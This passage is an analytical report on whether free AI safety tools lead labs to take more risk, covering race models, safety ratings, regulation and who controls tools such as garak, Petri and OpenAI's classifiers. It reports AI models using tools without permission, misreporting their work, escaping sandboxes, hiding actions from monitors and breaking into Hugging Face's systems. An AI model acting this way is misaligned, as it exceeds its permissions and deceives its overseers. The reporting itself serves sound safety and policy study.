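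OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed it to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, the model sometimes tried to use tools without permission and gave misleading accounts of its work.

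These decisions are good evidence of some restraint, because OpenAI delayed its most important work and withheld a model while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. But they don't show that OpenAI held back much. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI may still use the shelved model as a base for further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months after the cancellation.

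The reasons for the restraint are also mixed. An assistant that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and a company that didn't care about catastrophes might still refuse to sell it. The US Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

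The events are much weaker evidence about compensation. After the September incident, OpenAI cut off its training environments from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. It repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training. More safety work therefore led to more capability work, as Trammell's model predicts. But a company that intended to reduce its total risk would have done the same. To tell whether OpenAI was compensating, we would need to know what it would have trained and released if the repairs had been harder or had never been made.

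OpenAI's own rules tie safeguards to capability. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, which required stronger safeguards. Under such a rule, cheaper safeguards help the company release a dangerous model sooner. The rule is sensible if the safeguards remove most of the danger, but a supplier of free safeguards can't assume that the company's next model will be the same one it would have released without them.

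The evidence from released models is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which an earlier model, without the safeguards of the public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI therefore released a more capable model that was also safer on that measure. This could mean that added risk offset only part of the safety gain, or that the gain did not influence the decision to release the model.

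Underlying capability rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. In a test on recent flaws in browser software, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by restricting risky requests more tightly, which made the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted cybersecurity work. The cybersecurity capability available to customers may therefore have fallen, the opposite of risk compensation. However, the new model was initially worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and it more often left out problems when reporting on its work. These measurements can't be combined into a single level of risk.

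OpenAI also did most of this safety work itself, whereas Trammell's model concerns safety work by outsiders. These events therefore don't show how a lab would respond to a free tool it hadn't planned for. Better evidence would come from comparing labs that received a useful tool at different times to see whether each then moved its releases earlier.

### Tools that provoke less compensation

A safety tool leads to less extra risk-taking if it protects people from systems that developers would deploy anyway. For example, if a company already runs a chatbot, a filter that stops it from giving out customers' personal details mostly makes the chatbot safer. A method for controlling a much stronger system could do more good, but it could also persuade someone to deploy that system.

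Crowding out is a reason to make the opposite choice, because a free filter for today's chatbots is more likely to replace work that labs would have done themselves. A funder has to guess whether crowding out or added risk-taking is the larger problem, and the guess could reasonably differ between a lab that is racing ahead and one that is waiting for better safeguards.

Limits on deployment can directly prevent developers from offsetting added safety with more capability. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer deploys one unit of capability. If a regulator forbids any increase while outsiders double their safety work, the chance of survival rises to 0.78 instead of falling to 0.47. To enforce the limit, the regulator would have to measure capability well enough, which is much harder in practice than in the model.

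Tools that seem to work better than they do are the most dangerous. Suppose the true level of safety work is 2 but the developer believes it is 4. It then deploys three units of capability, instead of the one it would deploy if it knew the true level, and the chance of survival is only 0.22. This could happen if a tool fixed the embarrassing failures of current models but left a flaw that mattered only in stronger ones. The developer's current product would be popular and well behaved, so the developer would have little warning of problems in the next one.

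Tests can correct that mistake. If a test showed that the true level was 2, the developer would cut its deployment to one unit and the chance of survival would rise to 0.61, even though the test itself had made nothing safer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, because the company learned something bad about the model and did not release it to the public. Free evaluation frameworks such as Inspect can therefore reduce risk without giving developers a new safeguard to rely on.

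But a test helps in this way only if it shows that a system is less safe than its developer thought. A developer that had underestimated its system's safety would respond to an accurate test by deploying more. Tests are likely to help if developers tend to be too optimistic about safety, as Trout suspects.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests of the company's own containment in which agents escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. OpenAI made repairs in response, which gave it enough confidence to resume training. That confidence may be justified, but outsiders have limited means of checking. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.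 OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Good test results may also become less trustworthy as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result could make its developer overconfident and lead it to deploy more.

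## Free tools in a race between careful and careless firms

A lab that pauses for a month to test its model gives its rivals a month to get ahead. A free tool can shorten or lengthen that pause, and some firms will use the tool while others ignore it. Whether it makes the whole race safer therefore depends partly on which firms adopt it and what they do with any time it saves.

### The safety tax

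The safety tax is the extra time and money, or the lost performance, that comes from building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If an unsafe model would take a lab ten months and $1 billion, and a safe model that does the same things would take twelve months and $1.1 billion, the tax is two months and $100 million. Many researchers call it the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computing and time that slows development.

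The tax can be zero or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was prone to crashing, even if it otherwise performed brilliantly, so a carmaker gains little by skipping the safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the tax would be.

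A free filter lowers the safety tax (the extra time and money needed to make a system safe) for a lab that would otherwise have built its own. A free test can seem to raise that tax. If the test finds a flaw that takes a month to fix, a careful lab's schedule slips by a month, while a lab that never ran the test avoids the delay. But safety already required the fix, and the test only revealed the need for it.

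### Cheaper computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built the safety tax into a model of a race. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The firm's performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*).

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing the firm uses for performance and safety. *B* and *A* measure how productive that computing is. *β* and *α* measure how quickly the results grow as the firm uses more of it. *θ* is the size of the safety tax. When it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

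A firm avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all the firms' performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm suffers a loss.

The equations have no neat general solution, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the firms' best responses to each other for many combinations of values. They accepted a result if it held for every combination they tried, which is not a proof.

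For identical firms, they found that cheaper computing reduces the risk of disaster only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, each firm is 90% safe, and each doubles its spending on both performance and safety. Each firm becomes about 91% safe if *θ* is 0.5, but falls to 86% if *θ* is 2. In the second case, the extra safety work doesn't make up for the systems becoming harder to control.

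### A free safety tool in the same model

Firms can use cheap computing, unlike a free safety tool, to improve performance directly. A tool that makes safety work more productive is closer to an increase in *A*. The equations of Jensen and colleagues can show how such a tool would affect two hypothetical, identical firms.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1. Either firm can cause a disaster, which would harm each firm by as much as the prize is worth. Each firm starts out 90% safe, and the tool doubles *A* for any firm that adopts it.

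| | Adopter's share of computing spent on safety | Adopter's chance of winning | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither firm adopts** | (60% at both firms) | (50% each) | 19% |
| **One firm adopts** | 44% | 54% | 16.5% |
| **Both firms adopt** | 43% | 50% | 14% |

Firms that adopt the tool move computing from safety to performance. If both had adopted it and kept their original split, the chance of a disaster would have fallen to about 10%, so the race cancels about two fifths of the benefit. A firm that adopts the tool alone also becomes more likely to win, which counts against the claim that safety research handicaps careful firms.

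### Whom to help

Jensen and colleagues found that a funder who can help only one firm is often wrong to choose the careful one. They studied discounts on computing, so their results apply best to tools that free up a firm's resources for any use.

An enormous discount on computing for a single firm makes a disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it stops worrying about speed and spends its cheap computing on safety. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A firm that gained more from a more capable system would keep working to increase capability even if no rival could compete.

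With a smaller discount, the better firm to help depends on the safety tax. In one set of examples, the leader gets twice as much performance as the follower from the same computing, and the discount halves the safety tax for the firm that receives it. If the tax is low and either firm can cause a disaster, it is better to help the follower, because widening the leader's lead would push the follower to cut corners. At a higher tax, both firms are already reluctant to spend on safety. Helping the follower would then narrow the gap and make both race harder, so it is better to help the leader. At the highest taxes in these examples, helping neither firm is best.

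Whether it is safer to give free tools to a careful firm or to its rival depends on why the firm is careful. It may believe that safety is difficult and expensive. If its rival believes that safety is almost free, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the careful firm is safer. If the rival is only somewhat more optimistic, helping the rival can be safer.

A firm may also be careful because it fears a disaster more than its rival does. In that case, Jensen and colleagues often found it safer to help the careless firm. A careless firm that falls behind cuts its safety work to catch up. If it gets ahead, it is under less pressure and can be safer, while the careful firm behind it cuts its safety work less than the careless firm would. This conclusion is awkward for a funder, and it doesn't always hold. With some other parameter values, it is better to help the careful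 firm.

Jensen's own summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes plain discounts as not very promising and suggests that discounts only for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Someone who gives away software can't set that condition, because any firm can copy the software without passing an audit. Free installation help or expert time could come with conditions.

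### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

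In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that quits gives up its chance of winning and would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work. A free tool that saves a firm money is in effect an extra resource. If the result carries over, the same tool could make a race between two labs safer and a race between ten more dangerous. This is an inference from a model of general resources, and a tool that can only do safety work might have a better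 effect.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. A government lab that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI, and its private rivals might become more careful too. A private firm can have a similar effect if it commits to going slowly and its rivals believe it. Rivals have more to lose by rushing when someone else's AGI is less likely to end in catastrophe.

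*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three researchers, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In its model, all players end up equally active, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If real races work like that, a tool that appeals only to careful firms will do little. The disagreement about the number of competitors is also a reason not to rely on any single model of an AI race.

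### Gan's three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts half of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. With this allocation, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

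Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. Another version starts from 25%. The model is useful for comparing what labs do under different rules, given the same assumptions.

Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, but finishing early improves its own chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, a cut of 0.0025 would justify another month, because slowing down together would not hurt any lab's chance of winning. The labs would then take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

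Most of that difference comes from the prize. But Gan set the strength of the prize's incentive so that the labs would put half of their computing into capability research, so the prize's importance is partly a result of that choice. In the version with 25% risk, the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule.

A requirement that every lab spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by spending the entire remaining 75% on capability research. Under coordination, with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%. In another experiment Gan makes safety research more productive for every lab, which is closer to giving them all a free tool:

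| Productivity of safety research | Computing spent on capability | Risk if speed hadn't changed | Risk after labs speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As now** | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| **25% higher** | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| **50% higher** | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| **Twice as high** | 95% | 32% | 44% |

The labs in Gan's model respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety improvement. They still end up safer, whereas the developer in Trammell's model could respond to better safety by taking more total risk. Gan's labs were already going fast, so they had less caution to give up.

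The race may speed up less in reality than in Gan's model, where labs earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose nothing by diverting computing away from them. When safety productivity doubles, the model's labs stop serving customers altogether, which a real lab would soon have to justify to its investors.

Gan also finds that open source, in an ideal form, would slow labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published each capability advance immediately, none could get ahead by moving faster. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. The result doesn't carry over to safety tools, because a lab can use a published safety filter and still keep any lead it has in capability.

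### Does safety research put careless firms ahead?

Some people who want AI regulation argued in 2026 that voluntary safety research could backfire. Their argument has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
2. Safety work takes time and computing, so careful labs advance more slowly than careless ones.
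3. Careless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Unless governments require it, careful labs adopt new safety methods and careless labs mostly don't.

Each new method would therefore slow the careful labs a little, and their disadvantage would grow until a careless lab led the field. The advocates conclude that people who want safe AI should put more money and effort into policy, if necessary at the expense of research.

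The premise that careless labs are more dangerous is hard to dispute, at least among labs with similar models. It is also plausible that leads grow, though the advocates accept that the top labs are still close in capability. Rivals copy each other's advances, which could keep them close.

Some evidence suggests that caution loses companies customers. Anthropic first released its powerful Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations, and the Pentagon banned the company's technology after a disagreement about safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A less careful company might have sold the model more widely and kept the Pentagon's business. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, also rank highest for safety in the Future of Life Institute's rankings. Perhaps rich companies have the money to be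 both fast and safe. Careless labs hadn't pulled ahead by mid-2026.

The weakest part of the argument is that it treats all safety research as extra work. Suppose a careful lab spends four months on safety before each release and two careless rivals spend one month each. The three are otherwise equal. In Gan's model each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, which gives these results:

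| | Careful lab's delay relative to rivals | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| **No new tool** | 3 months | 28.5% |
| **New test adds a month, and only the careful lab runs it** | 4 months | 27.0% |
| **New tool halves safety work, and all three use it** | 1.5 months | 30.9% |
| **New tool halves safety work, and only the careful lab uses it** | 1 month | 31.7% |

The argument holds for the test that adds a month but not for the tool that saves work, because the careful lab had the most work to save. The tool narrows the gap between careful and careless labs even if every lab adopts it, and narrows it further if the careless labs don't.

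The test's effect is small here, but it would be larger if being first mattered more. If a head start were twice as decisive, the extra month would cut the careful lab's chance of winning from 24.2% to 21.5%. If small leads also grow over time, as the advocates expect, a few such tests could have a large effect.

The race doesn't always become more dangerous when a lab falls behind. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. But Gan's labs are all equally dangerous at a given speed, whereas the argument assumes that the labs pulling ahead are the more dangerous ones. The work of Jensen and colleagues is more relevant because the firms in it differ in how much they fear disaster. Even there, a careless firm with a comfortable lead may become more careful, though this is only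 slightly reassuring.

Many tools save some work and create other work. Inspect saves a lab from building its own test software, but the tests find problems that someone has to fix. A funder worried about slowing careful labs could release fixes along with the tests, or look first for tools that speed up something careful labs already do.

### When everyone has the tool

A firm's safety work can also show customers and regulators that it is careful. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such signals work, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard or expensive to get one. Observers learn nothing from a signal that everyone can send with the same small amount of effort or money.

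Suppose customers will pay $10 million more to a firm they believe is careful, and a serious in-house testing system costs $12 million. A careful firm acts on the results and avoids $5 million in accidents, so it gains $3 million. A careless firm would ignore the results, so it would lose $2 million by building the system. It therefore doesn't build one, and customers can tell the two firms apart.

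Now a nonprofit releases an equally good system that costs $1 million to install. Both firms install it and announce that they have. Customers can no longer tell which firm is careful, so they pay each an extra $5 million. The careless firm makes $4 million, though it never reads the tool's results. The careful firm makes $9 million, more than before, because it doesn't have to build its own system.

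However, the customers are worse informed, and they are paying extra for safety that only one of the firms provides. A new careful firm would also find it harder to stand out.

Careful firms can look for signals that careless ones would still find hard to send. They might publish all their test results, including the bad ones, let outsiders choose the tests, or promise not to release a model that fails. Free tools make some of these signals more useful because outsiders can run the same software and compare results, so a firm's score matters more than whether it has the tool.

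### Evidence from firms with low safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to create this kind of reputational pressure with its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, and no company did better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is 3. According to the full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

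The previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), also showed a gap between the leaders and the rest. Three of eight companies got a C+ for their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what they will do about dangerous capabilities, and none of the other five did better than a D+. The order below the top three changed between the two editions, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

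These grades show only roughly which companies are careless, and they are a poor measure of how safe the companies' models are. The panel relied on public information and on what companies told it. NDTV reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may be due to not responding. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit a company that publishes its models for others to download and change.

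The grades also don't show whether a company uses free tools. Mistral offers its customers a safety classifier but came last. A company could run every free scanner available and still fail because it has no plan for a dangerous result, or get a decent grade with tools it built itself.

We can learn little about careless labs from the users that tool owners name in public. Apollo Research, METR and the British and American governments' testing institutes all use Inspect or the tests built on it, but testing is their job. Google and OpenAI helped to found ROOST, and both are in the index's top three. That fits the idea that careful firms contribute more to shared safety work, though a firm can fund a tool without using it. Lists of users also leave out the firms that matter most here, those that looked at a tool and did nothing.

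System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards, could be better evidence. A card that names a public test and gives the score shows that somebody ran the test. But developers write their own cards and choose what to include. A firm that publishes no card might run the tests privately or not run them at all.

Download counts are even weaker evidence. A student may download a scanner for an essay, and one company's automated systems may download it a thousand times. Even a firm that runs the scanner may not act on the results. If the scanner finds 40 successful attacks, the firm can fix the underlying weakness, or it can block only those 40 prompts and let slightly reworded versions through. Either way, the firm will do well on the next scan.

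The index's top companies show that a company can know more about its models' dangers while promising less about what it will do. OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. Yet the reviewers found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Later in the year, OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so a weaker promise doesn't always mean that a company will ignore a bad result.

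### Making the tools compulsory

Many of these problems arise because firms can choose whether to use a tool. A government could instead require every developer to meet a minimum standard. Careless firms could then no longer gain time on careful ones by skipping the work.

Free tools make such a rule easier to afford. Suppose a regulator wants every chatbot tested against 500 known attacks. If each developer had to build its own scanner for $2 million, a startup with $3 million would have to spend two-thirds of its cash to comply, and the industry would have a good argument against the rule. If a free scanner cuts the cost to $50,000 of staff time, that argument is much weaker. The free scanner also shows that the test is possible and gives every firm the same test. Funders of safety research and supporters of regulation therefore need each other more than the argument about careless labs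 suggests.

The United States has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Signing required little of xAI, which had failed the safety index that summer, so it is weak evidence of the company's commitment to safety, though the audits could still provide stronger evidence.

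The accord acknowledges that governments might later turn these steps into law. Gan argues that even then they would not slow the race, because they leave each lab free to choose its speed. The experiment with a 25% safety share works like a strict and perfectly enforced safety standard, but the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. That reduction would still be well worth having. To get anywhere near 4.1%, governments would also have to limit the pace of capability research, which scanners cannot do.

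A standard also has to cover what firms do with the results. If a rule only requires firms to run a test, they may run it, file the report and change nothing. The regulator could require them to fix serious failures before release and have an outsider repeat the test, though this would take more staff and cause more delay.

The three companies that failed the index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are from three different countries. An American law could bind xAI everywhere, but it would apply to DeepSeek and Mistral mainly through what they sell in the United States. Even there, it may be difficult to enforce for models that anyone can download.

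## Who controls a safety tool after its release

A government that makes every AI developer run the same test gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the test. If the maintainer drops a question that one company's model keeps failing, the model passes without becoming any safer. Giving the test away doesn't settle who can make such changes.

### Five powers

Control over a tool consists of several powers, which different people can hold. For garak, Nvidia's vulnerability scanner, they are the powers to:

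1. use the tool, by running garak against a chatbot
2. change it, for example by rewriting one of its attacks
3. exclude other people from using it
4. decide what enters the official version that most people download
5. define what counts as unsafe, such as whether a chatbot that names a poison but gives no dose has failed

Nvidia publishes garak under a permissive licence, so anyone can run it or change their own copy without asking Nvidia. Nvidia still decides what enters the official version. It also writes the rules for deciding whether an attack worked, though users can replace them in their own copies.

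In a 1992 study of property rights over natural resources, Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided ownership in a similar way. For example, someone may have the right to catch fish but no say over when the season opens, or a say over the season but no right to sell the fishery.

### Five forms of release

| | Use | Change | Exclude others | Official version | Define "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
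| **Permissive licence** | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Maintainer | Maintainer by default, anyone in their own copy |
| **Licence with use restrictions** | Anyone who meets the terms | Same people, within the terms | Owner, through the courts | Owner | Owner by default, users within the terms |
| **Downloadable weights** | Anyone with the hardware, subject to the licence | Anyone able to retrain the model, subject to the licence | Owner, through any licence terms | Developer | Developer's training, unless users retrain it or write the policy |
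| **Hosted service** | Customers | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner, sometimes with settings for customers |
| **Approved-user access** | People the owner approves | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and sell a tool if they keep the copyright notice and meet a few other small conditions. Other licences add restrictions. Under Meta's licence for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission to use it. Meta can sue anyone who breaks the licence, but only if it finds out about the violation.

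Weights can come with either kind of licence, but they have their own row because they are harder to change than ordinary code. A programmer can read garak's code to see why it marked an answer as a failure. A classifier's weights are billions of numbers, and somebody who dislikes its judgements has to retrain it, usually without the data its developer used.

### What an owner can take back

The owner of a hosted service can raise its price, change what it blocks or shut it down. An owner that has published a tool can't recall the copies, and the copyright permission in the Apache 2.0 licence is explicitly irrevocable. A company can therefore start with a hosted service and publish the tool later, but it can't undo the release.

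Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that the power to cut people off is worth less than it sounds. It comes from a company's contract with its customers, not from the model, so it doesn't affect people who use someone else's model. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. The argument is sound where a good substitute is freely available, but otherwise an owner that cuts off a customer does take something away.

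Mistral already ran a safety classifier on its own servers when it released another, Shieldstral, as open weights under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Mistral can refuse customers access only to the hosted classifier.

Owners of open tools keep the name and can choose a different licence for later versions. The company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source licence in March 2024. Within about a week, a group that included Amazon and Google had forked it, copying the last open version and developing it separately. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, took in the fork, called Valkey. The company brought back an open-source licence for Redis the following year.

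The threat of a fork limits what an owner can do, but forking costs money. Suppose a scanner costs $400,000 a year to maintain, and its owner makes a decision that costs each of ten users $50,000 a year. None of them would fork it alone. Together they lose $500,000 a year, so a shared fork would save them money. But the fork would be a public good for the ten users, and each would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. An owner can therefore impose large costs on its users before they leave.

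Forking works less well for tests than for filters. A company that forks a filter gets one that suits it better. But if five companies each fork a benchmark, nobody can compare their scores, and the official version is valuable mainly because everyone uses it. For a test, control over the official version is therefore probably the most important of the five powers, especially if a law refers to the test.

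### OpenAI's classifiers and who writes the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers with downloadable weights, under Apache 2.0. An older kind of classifier learns one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new examples and retrain it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy in ordinary language along with each message, reason about whether the message breaks the policy, and give a verdict. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, gives the example of a shop that doesn't want its chatbot to be rude or to reveal its internal rules on refunds. The shop can change what the classifier blocks by editing the policy.

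ROOST, the nonprofit behind Osprey and Coop, helped OpenAI test the classifiers and set up a community where users of such models can compare results. That gives users some influence, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a new official version and what to train it on.

Users write the policy that defines what is unsafe, but OpenAI keeps some influence over how the classifier applies it. If a policy bans "harassment", whether the classifier flags a cruel joke between friends depends partly on its training. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". This concern is weaker for a tool that follows the user's policy than for one with fixed rules, but it is still reasonable because a small company without a safety team is likely to copy a sample policy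 and never check the hard cases.

Another criticism is that the classifiers may give companies a false sense of security. Nolan reports that attackers who have a classifier's weights can more easily develop messages that get past it. Suppose the shop's classifier catches 95% of ordinary messages that break the policy but only 20% of messages designed to fool it. If the shop tests only ordinary messages, it will think it is much better protected than it is.

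The same can happen with a closed classifier, though attackers would have to work harder. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that his group had accidentally found a method that beat all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thinks that determined attackers will get through anyway and that a free classifier is useful against everyone else. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expects some harm in the short term, but stronger defences later as more people study how the classifiers fail.

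That seems right about the tool itself, but it doesn't help a shop that believes it is safe today. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing how often the classifiers fail against attacks designed for them. Anyone else could do the same because the weights are public. Outsiders couldn't test a filter on a company's own servers as thoroughly.

### Petri and the company that takes its own test

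Anthropic released Petri, a tool for auditing how models behave, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model acts out the situation, playing the people and software the assistant deals with. Another model then reads the conversation and scores the assistant for problems such as deception. Petri's MIT licence lets anybody rewrite the situations or the scoring instructions.

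Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. The transfer gave Meridian control of the official version, while the licence still let anyone use or modify Petri. Before the transfer, Anthropic maintained a test used to evaluate both its own models and its rivals' models. A rival with a bad score could have blamed the scoring instructions, and outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the complaint was fair.

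Anthropic still has influence over the tool after the transfer. Its researchers designed the tool and chose the kinds of misbehaviour it first tested for, and most users will probably keep those choices. Anthropic can also keep a private version with better tests. But it gave up the power that rivals had most reason to distrust, and lost little by doing so.

### GPT-6 Astra and access by approval

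OpenAI has kept all five powers over the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. A hospital's security team could use the model as a safety tool to find and repair flaws in its software, but an attacker could use it to find and exploit the same flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI decides who joins and what the model will do for them, and a hospital security team that it turns down can't fork Astra.

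Anthropic runs a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations use its Mythos model for cyber defence. They include the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains much of the free software that websites and companies rely on. Khudairi (2026), in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far*, reports that the foundation's teams used Mythos to scan 230 code repositories in three days. Anyone who uses the software can benefit from the repairs, including people Anthropic would not approve as Mythos users. A closed tool can therefore help produce a public good, as long as its owner picks users who share what they find.

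Requiring approval works badly for someone who needs help immediately. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

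The makers of the closed tools decided what counted as unsafe, and their definition included Hugging Face's defence. Nvidia, which benefits commercially from open models, uses this incident to argue for them. The incident is also consistent with a more modest conclusion, that defenders should arrange approved access before anyone attacks them. But defenders could lose that access if the owner changed its mind, while they could keep using a model they had already downloaded.

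### Four kinds of steward

A tool's steward is the body that maintains it and decides what goes into it. The steward can be a company, as with garak. A company can move quickly and pay its own engineers, but it can also lose interest, and its competitors may suspect that the tool favours its products.

A foundation has no competing product. Apache's AI programme has a charter, which its head presented to the foundation's board, but it depends partly on donated access to AI models, so the companies that sell those models have some influence over what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, which maintains Inspect, has no product to sell either and doesn't need donors, but it answers to ministers, who can change its priorities.

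Industry alliances bring together companies that would distrust a tool owned by one of the others. Their weakness is that the members may be writing rules for themselves. Some alliances deal with this by separating control of money from technical decisions. The charter of the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, puts a governing board in charge of the organisation but opens the technical work to non-members too. At the AI Alliance, the boards handle finance and legal matters and generally stay out of daily project decisions.

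This separation prevents a sponsor from buying a decision directly, but a sponsor can still pay most of the engineers who do the work.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

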